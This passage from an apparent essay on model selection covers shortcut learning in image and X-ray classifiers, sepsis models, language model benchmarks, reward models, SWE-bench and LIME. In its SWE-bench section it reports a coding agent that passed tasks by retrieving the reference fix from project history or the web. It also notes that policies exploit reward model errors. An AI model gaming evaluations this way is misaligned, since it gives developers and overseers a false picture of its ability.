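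The readable model had an AUC of 0.857 on the held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so readability no longer reduced accuracy on this dataset. When readability does reduce accuracy, the loss is not trivial. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, argues for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. A hospital that chooses the less accurate model accepts more ordinary errors in exchange for being able to find the dangerous ones. The pneumonia project had no figures for how many dangerous errors the network would have made.

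### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

A classifier that gets the right answer from the wrong evidence is often called a Clever Hans predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people questioning him. He could not answer without seeing them.

The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison. One classifier was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small-scale patterns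 in a picture as a long list of numbers and feeds the list to a linear classifier.

The benchmark measures average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is 100 when every horse photograph ranks above all the others. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45 on horses and the network scored 81.60, a difference that is not statistically significant.

To see what each score rested on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from a model's output f(x) and passes it back through the model step by step until each pixel p has a share R_p, with the shares adding up to the output:

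Σ R_p = f(x).

The highest shares fell on the horse and rider for the network, but often on the bottom left corner for the Fisher-vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark.

When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it a horse. These were individual examples, but heatmaps averaged over all the horse photographs showed the same concentration in the corner.

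The Fisher-vector classifier could easily use the tag because it computes separate numbers for eight areas of the picture. A mark that always appears in the same corner therefore has its own inputs, and the linear classifier can give them large weights. The classifier had also learned to recognise boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

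Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher-vector classifier to fail on horses in real-world pictures. The absence of the tag would not be enough to cause that failure. Four-fifths of the benchmark's horse pictures have no tag, and the classifier recognises many of them from the rider, the hurdles or the horse itself. Removing every tag could make it miss at most the tagged fifth. Pictures of horses away from riding competitions might cause more errors, since they would also lack hurdles.

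Most developers using the benchmark would not have chosen the wrong model either. Averaged over all 20 kinds of object, the network scored 72.12 and the Fisher-vector classifier 59.99. Only someone who needed to find just horses would have faced a tie. The two models also had different training data. The network had first learned from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses, so the comparison can't show whether it avoided relying on the tag because of its design or because it had seen more horses.

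The network used sounder evidence for horses than the other model did, but it had its own shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures these strips were usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Filling them in differently strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only with a program that sorts heatmaps into groups.

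### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Radiology has a problem similar to that of copyright tags. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks of the same design to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They held out some patients from each of the two sites for testing, and used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network only as an outside test.

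| Training data | AUC on held-out X-rays from the same source | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. Within each hospital, it was no better than the model trained only there. Its higher combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are picked at random from the combined test set, nearly three quarters of the time the first will be from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

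Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves.

In the next experiment, the researchers assembled five sets, each with 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai cases. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a new model on each set and tested it on held-out cases with the same split, then on cases from Indiana.

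| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, held-out cases | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.50 in the first row, 0.71 where the rates are 9% and 1%, and 0.76 where they are 9.9% and 0.1%. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the models scored on held-out data and the lower they scored at Indiana, so the order of the five models reversed completely. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the margins of error, about 0.09 either way, overlap. But if the five models were equally good there, the chance of an exact reversal would be only 1 in 120.

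Each of the five models had its own held-out set, so no developer would have compared them on these scores. But developers face a similar choice whenever they pool data from several hospitals. If they train one model on the data as collected and another on a balanced sample, then test both on held-out data as collected, the first will probably score higher even if it performs worse at other hospitals.

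The ranking of the three models in the first table did not reverse. The joint model, which could gain most from recognising the hospital, was still the best at Indiana, although its lead over the Mount Sinai model shrank from 0.129 to 0.059, and that smaller lead could be due to chance. It was trained on far more X-rays than any of the five engineered models, which may have helped it more than the shortcut hurt it.

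Held-out accuracy can mislead even when all the data come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy on any held-out set from the hospital by recognizing the scanner, then lose that gain when the hospital replaced its equipment.

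### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had trained on images of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. A model can classify every image in such data correctly by identifying which collection it came from. A model that relies on the lungs can't do better, and will usually do worse because some infected patients have normal X-rays. Choosing by held-out accuracy therefore favours the model that identifies the collection.

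DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a classifier of this kind. Their X-rays of infected patients came from an online collection of 408 images, many cropped from scientific papers, and their X-rays of uninfected patients came from the NIH. The model did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers had expected a model trained on the Spanish images to do better because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region, but it also did well on its own held-out images and poorly on the first dataset.

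The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the drop. Some patients with a positive laboratory test might have had nothing visible on their X-rays, so they counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the drop remained. It also remained when they replaced the large network with a smaller one or with logistic regression. A developer comparing these designs would have found no safe choice, because they all learned from the same faulty data.

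Feature attributions highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect as the markers on the infected patient's image, and only four did on the uninfected patient's. Moving the shoulders to the top of an uninfected patient's X-ray raised the odds about 700-fold. These single-image results show that the model used the markers and shoulders in those images, but they don't measure how much of its accuracy came from them.

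An outside test would not have exposed some of the shortcuts. Patient position differed between infected and uninfected patients in both the American and the Spanish data, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from either source. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that shortcuts may also account for part of the performance that remained in Spain, and that external validation alone is not enough. Zech and colleagues give a plainer example, the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. As with asthma, the treatment affects the data everywhere, so a classifier that detects tubes would do well at almost any hospital but would miss the patients who haven't been treated yet.

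Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to look for one suspected shortcut at a time, and found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. It found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, comes from the project that supplied the infected patients in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data, where position was still a problem. A clean result therefore applies only to the shortcuts tested for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically usable X-ray models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as one major reason.

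### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that when Wong and colleagues externally validated the model in 2021, they found an AUC of 0.63, well below earlier reports of its accuracy. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

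There is less evidence about the cause than in the X-ray studies, and nobody has shown that the model relied on a shortcut as the classifiers for horses and COVID-19 did. It used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), so it could not adapt to how a hospital orders tests or records diagnoses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations. Some of this variation may come from the method of evaluation. The model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and a study that keeps only the highest prediction for each patient can get a different AUC from one that counts every prediction. A single external validation is therefore a poor guide to how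 the model will perform at another hospital.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Local training may explain much of the improvement, but the model's design and the definition of sepsis used in training also changed. Testing a locally trained model on later patients at the same hospital is also closer to an ordinary held-out test than to the test that the first version failed. Performance still varied a good deal between institutions and most alerts were still false, so the study recommends that each hospital validate the model itself.

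These figures don't show that a hospital chose the wrong model by buying the first version, because they don't measure whether another model, or the hospital's existing warning scores, would have done better on the same patients.

### Shortcuts learned without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on the internal representations of a large network trained on unlabelled images or text. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applied attribution methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation to models trained without labels and found that Clever Hans effects were widespread. It describes itself as the first study to show this.

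So labels can't be the only source of shortcuts. In the horse and X-ray cases, the models learned to use the tag or the hospital because it predicted the label they were trained on. A model trained without labels can still pick up a feature because it is prominent in the data or makes pictures easy to group. If several candidates use the same pretrained network, they may all inherit its shortcut, and their held-out scores will then not separate a sound candidate from an unsound one. Comparing candidates with different pretrained networks at least gives the developer a chance of finding one without the shortcut.

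### Whether outside tests change the choice

Most of these studies report how far a model's score fell on outside data. Only a few tested several models on both internal and outside data, which is the comparison a developer needs to choose between them.

*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compared four network designs for sorting children's X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. On a public dataset from Guangzhou, SE-ResNet-50 did best, with an average F-score of 0.842. It remained the best in every category on images from a hospital in Hainan, which were labeled partly from laboratory tests for the pathogen. The largest drop in average F-score between the two datasets was 0.193, for one of the other designs, whose score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.323. The study describes repeating "the same classification experiments" on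 the Hainan images, which could mean that it retrained the networks. If so, the result would concern the transfer of designs rather than trained models, as in *ImageNot*.

The ranking by held-out accuracy also held on outside data for the three models that Zech and colleagues trained on unmanipulated data, but it reversed for the five whose training data they had manipulated. Results for larger collections of models fall between these two. For the models that Salaudeen and colleagues trained, the ranking carried over fairly well to chest X-rays from another hospital system and to tissue images from one new hospital, but much less well to tissue images from a second new hospital.

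In medical imaging, outside tests have usually lowered the scores of all the models and only sometimes changed which was best. The ranking changed when some models could gain more than others from a shortcut and the outside data removed that gain. Models that learn from the same images in much the same way tend to use the same shortcut, so the outside test shows that none of them is good enough rather than that another was better.

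### Which cases reach publication

A finding that a classifier works as expected at a second hospital is less interesting to publish than a failure. If 50 of 1,000 classifiers had a serious shortcut, and researchers published all 50 of these cases but only one in ten of the others, readers would see 50 failures and 95 successes. They would conclude that about a third of classifiers are faulty, when the true figure is 5%. The examples of the horses, the X-rays and the COVID-19 detectors show that shortcuts occur in serious work and how they arise, but not how common they are.

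Selection also works in the other direction, keeping some failures out of the literature. Companies have little reason to publish a failed validation of their own product, and researchers can't report shortcuts they haven't found. The copyright tag went unnoticed in a heavily used benchmark, and researchers looking for faults of exactly that kind missed the aeroplane shortcut. The COVID-19 study is a special case because DeGrave and colleagues picked a data collection method they already suspected, though several published detectors had used it.

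Zech and colleagues come closer to a fair count, since they report all five comparisons between a naturally trained model's own hospitals and an outside one. The model scored significantly lower at the outside hospital in three. In the other two, the outside hospital was Indiana, which had 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop. The researchers did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and five comparisons within three hospital systems are weak evidence about medicine as a whole. To estimate how often held-out accuracy picks the wrong model, researchers would have to list the models and hospitals before seeing any scores, test every model at every hospital, and publish the results whether or not the models' ranking changed.

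## Language models, reward models and coding agents

Researchers can more easily count how often held-out scores lead to the wrong choice of model for language models than for hospital classifiers, because they can download dozens of language models and run them all on the same public tests. Developers also use several kinds of held-out score. While training a model on raw text, they track its loss on text it has not seen. Later they compare benchmark results, and when they train a model on human preferences, they check how often a separate reward model agrees with those preferences.

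### Equal loss, unequal results

A language model first learns to predict words, either the next word in a text or one that the developer has hidden. If it gives the correct word probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. Developers average this loss over held-out text and generally prefer the model with the lower average, since models with low loss usually do well on later tasks.

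Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested how well a language model's pre-training loss predicts its performance on downstream tasks. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

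| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical model that represents a sentence only by the exact probabilities of the possible words. It has the lowest loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. No developer would accidentally end up with it or the model in the second row. Both show that a model can predict words almost perfectly without representing a sentence in a way that helps with anything else.

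Ordinary training produced smaller gaps. Accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The advantage was 6.9 points on the text from the random grammar, but only 2.0 points on more realistic text generated by an existing language model. Liu and colleagues link these gains to flatter solutions, in which small changes to a model's weights raise its loss less. They prove, under some assumptions, that standard training moves towards such solutions once the loss reaches its minimum. They did not have the computing resources to train models that close to the minimum on real text, where differences in loss are larger and probably more informative.

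### Small models as a guide to larger ones

Developers can't train a full-size model on every collection of text they might use, so many train small models on the candidate collections and assume that the collection that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models, one for each combination of 14 sizes, 25 collections and three random seeds. The largest models had a billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network).

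Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 collections of training text by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then compared that ranking with the one for billion-parameter models. About 80% of the 300 possible pairs were in the same order, so choosing by the small models' accuracy would pick the worse collection in about 60 pairs. But a 150-million-parameter run takes only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and the researchers increased the text in step with the parameters.

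Some wrong choices are probably unavoidable. Even at a billion parameters, accuracy on most tasks can have a standard deviation of up to two points between runs on the same collection, so collections of nearly equal quality are hard to rank. How well small models rank the collections also depends on the benchmark. Their ranking was good on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but close to random on the yes/no questions of BoolQ until the models were nearly at full scale.

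On two programming benchmarks, the small models failed so often that their accuracy was almost useless for comparing the collections. Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which varies even when the model gets everything wrong, and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from near chance to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several small sizes and extrapolating, but none gave better choices for the same amount of compute than ranking models of a single size. However, results at a single size can't show that one collection will overtake another at larger sizes. A billion parameters is small for a current language model, so the 80% figure may not hold for leading developers, who have to predict across a much larger increase in size.

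### Unequal preparation for the test

All the models in the ImageNet studies were tested on categories they had been built to recognise, and most had learned from the same photographs. Developers of language models, however, choose their own training text. If it contains a benchmark's questions and answers, this leakage inflates the model's score. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe the practice of training on material relevant to the test task but not on the test itself, which is legitimate but has a similar effect. They argue that one family of models may then appear better than another only because it had more practice. They correct for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

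Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each combination, they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training examples and scored it on the test set. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings on different benchmarks agreed. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

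| Rankings compared | τ, tested directly | Same order | τ, after equal preparation | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 76% | 0.76 | 88% |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 62% | 0.74 | 87% |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 78% | 0.84 | 92% |

When Zhang and colleagues tested language models directly, even two benchmarks of the same skill often produced different rankings. Once the models had all had the same preparation, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The thesis that model rankings replicate, which rests mostly on image classifiers, therefore fits language models much better after they have been prepared in the same way.

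The result matters most to a developer who plans to fine-tune the chosen model. Someone who will use a model without fine-tuning it should still look at its direct scores, as Zhang and colleagues accept, because lack of preparation is a real weakness in that case. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the main factor behind the equalised scores rises with pretraining compute. Agreement is likely to be lower among models of similar size, as with the accuracy-on-the-line plots.

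The same experiment partly supports choosing models by loss. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted articles and posts from 2025, which were too new to be in their training data. For base models (those not trained to follow instructions), this ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, meaning that about 89% of pairs were in the same order. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, because learning to follow instructions tends to improve benchmark scores but make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

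It isn't obvious how to prepare models equally. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one mathematical model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method that needs only one labelled example. The model trains first on that example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second stage, it gets a reward for giving the most common answer among its own attempts.

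Before this treatment, fine-tuned versions of one base model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, except for versions trained on a stronger model's output. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the apparent gain in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But their treatment is a form of training, and may have taught the base model much of what the fine-tuned versions had already learned. The fine-tuned version is still the better choice for someone who can't retrain a model, but a developer who plans to train the model further has little reason to prefer it because of the 27-point lead.

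Rankings sometimes carry over well without any extra training. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 models on translated versions of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on tests originally written in the target language. For Swedish, Estonian and Lithuanian tests with similar subject matter, τ between the two rankings was 0.87 to 0.89, and the top five models were the same. For a test of knowledge specific to Sweden, τ was 0.51. The paper cautions that the high figures may be partly because strong models do well on most tests.

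### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

Developers often train a language model with a second model, called a reward model, that scores its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs of answers in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Developers choose a reward model by this accuracy, but its purpose is to help produce a good language model.

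A reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the language model trained on it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two in an artificial setting, where reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, similarly warns that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. It recommends copying the recipe behind the top reward model and adapting it to one's own training, instead of using that model directly.

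Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model P scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model Q scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong.

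In the simplest version of the training method, each answer has one adjustable weight, and the average true value v initially rises at the rate

dv/dt = Σ p² (r − r̄)(g − ḡ),

where p is an answer's probability, r its score from the reward model, g its true value, and r̄ and ḡ are the averages. Each p is 1/3, so the rate is 0.01/9 with P and 0.25/9 with Q. The less accurate reward model improves the language model 25 times as fast.

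Multiplying P's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But developers usually put reward models on a common scale already, and most of the spread in a reward model's scores can come from answers that the language model hardly ever gives. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the language model is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is this variance at the start of training. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

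To test this, they trained five reward models for the same small language model, varying the share of training pairs that came from the language model's own answers rather than a ready-made dataset. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement, and made a sixth reward model by moving the high-quality model's scores closer together without changing their order. The last column of the table ranks the six by true improvement after one pass through the training prompts. This ranking is inferred from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report, which fit only this order.

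| Training pairs from the language model itself | Reward variance | Accuracy, its own answers | Accuracy, ready-made answers | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The improvement had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the ready-made ones. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The reward model with perfect accuracy came fifth of six, and the most accurate of the others on ready-made answers came last.

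The negative correlations depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but unhelpful. Without it, the rank correlation between improvement and accuracy on the language model's own answers is 0.6. Reward variance also gives 0.6 because it puts the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations among those five. Accuracy on the ready-made answers still has a rank correlation of −0.3 with improvement. Five reward models are too few for a reliable estimate, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship depends on which ones a study includes. The results more firmly support measuring accuracy on answers from the language model that will be trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also supports this. In its experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with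 the resulting language model's performance, and accuracy on the training prompts was a much better guide.

Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models with several language models. The best reward model depended on the language model, so no single ranking would suit every developer. One of the four had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the true quality of the answers did not rise as much. Accuracy also becomes more important the longer training lasts, because a language model can eventually learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

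In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which answer it picks, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. *RewardBench 2* finds that scores on its benchmark are a good guide for this use.

### Broken coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader tests it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the benchmark, partly because training data increasingly contained the problems. According to a summary by the website Useful Machines, OpenAI had also checked 138 problems that its model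 o3 did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems its model often failed. But 59.4% of the 138 problems it picked is 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is already more than the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. By July it had audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who checked the full set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests require the exact class names used in the original solution, which an agent would have to guess or remember.

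Broken tasks can change the ranking only if some agents pass them, and agents seem to pass many. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro in a test by Cursor, which makes coding tools. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 17 of those 87 points came from broken tasks. Either the tests for those tasks were too lenient or the agent had some other way to get the expected answer.

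Cursor found evidence of the latter. The agent had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. Without access to either, its score fell to 73.0%. Cursor's own model dropped by a similar amount, so this flaw seems to have inflated both scores more than it changed their order.

Broken tasks can change how agents rank if some agents pass more of them than others. Suppose 30% of tasks are broken. An agent that solves 80% of the sound tasks and passes 10% of the broken ones scores 59.0%. Another that solves 75% of the sound tasks and passes 30% of the broken ones scores 61.5%, although the first is better at programming.

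### Patches that pass tests but aren't usable

Even a sound test checks only part of what a software project needs. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as they would real contributions. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68.

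After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed. Their reasons ranged from poor style to damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. METR had earlier compared test results with its own staff's judgement, but on only 18 tasks and with one model. In the larger study, the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the patch, so the gap doesn't measure what agents could do with some help.

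METR's results show that a lead on the tests can overstate or understate how much better one model's patches are than another's, though METR does not argue against using the benchmark to compare models. Of the 95 tasks in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly improved. Many of the extra passing patches had bad code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Claude Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

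GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, one more than Claude Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A team that has to maintain the code could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4 despite its lower score. Weaker evidence suggests that the gap between how often code passes the tests and how often maintainers accept it grows with newer models. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

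## Choosing between models with the help of explanations

The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR could read the code and see what was wrong with it. A trained classifier is a large set of numbers, so a developer has to look for its faults indirectly, for instance with feature attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues developed the attribution method LIME partly to help people choose between models, and they tested it for that purpose with simulated users and then with real ones.

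### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME treats the classifier as a closed box. It alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For one prediction, the steps are:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts, each present or absent. In a text the parts are words. In an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and an absent patch is greyed out.
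2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random. The number of parts removed is random too.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the recorded probabilities, using only a small number of parts, K.

The weight that a part receives in the formula is its attribution score. If x is the original input, z an altered copy, z′ the list of ones and zeros that describes the copy, f the classifier and g the linear formula, the fit minimises

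L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over all the copies and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the proximity weight. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on how many words the copy shares with the original. For a post of 100 different words and a σ of 0.25, a copy that has lost ten words has a weight of 0.96, and one that has lost fifty has a weight of 0.25. The formula therefore describes how the classifier behaves near this one post and may be wrong about others.

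To keep the explanation short, LIME first applies Lasso, a fitting method that sets most weights to zero, until K parts remain. It then recalculates their weights by ordinary least squares.

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.90 probability of "Atheism". The probability is 0.60 without the word "Posting", 0.75 without "Host" and 0.95 without "God". If the effects add up, the weights are +0.30, +0.15 and −0.05, and the formula is

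g = 0.50 + 0.30 × Posting + 0.15 × Host − 0.05 × God,

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Two header words push the prediction towards atheism, and the only word about religion pushes slightly the other way. With both header words gone, the formula gives 0.45, and the post would count as Christian.

The effects of removing words don't always add up. Suppose the probability stays at 0.90 if either header word is present and falls to 0.50 only when both are missing. Removing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. LIME also tries copies that lack both. If the four combinations have equal weight, it gives each word a score of +0.20. These scores correctly point to the header, although the formula is off by 0.10 for every combination.

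Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear formula may fit well if the classifier behaves irregularly even close to the input. LIME can measure the fit on the altered copies and report it to the user. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. For example, removing patches won't reveal that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their overall sepia tone. The method was also slow for large networks in 2016. Explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, but about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

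### Choosing which predictions to show

A developer comparing two models can't read thousands of explanations, and a few picked at random may all show the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small set of predictions whose explanations together cover the model's most important features.

The procedure starts with a table W, which has a row for each example and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's LIME score in example i, ignoring its sign. The importance of a word is

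I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij),

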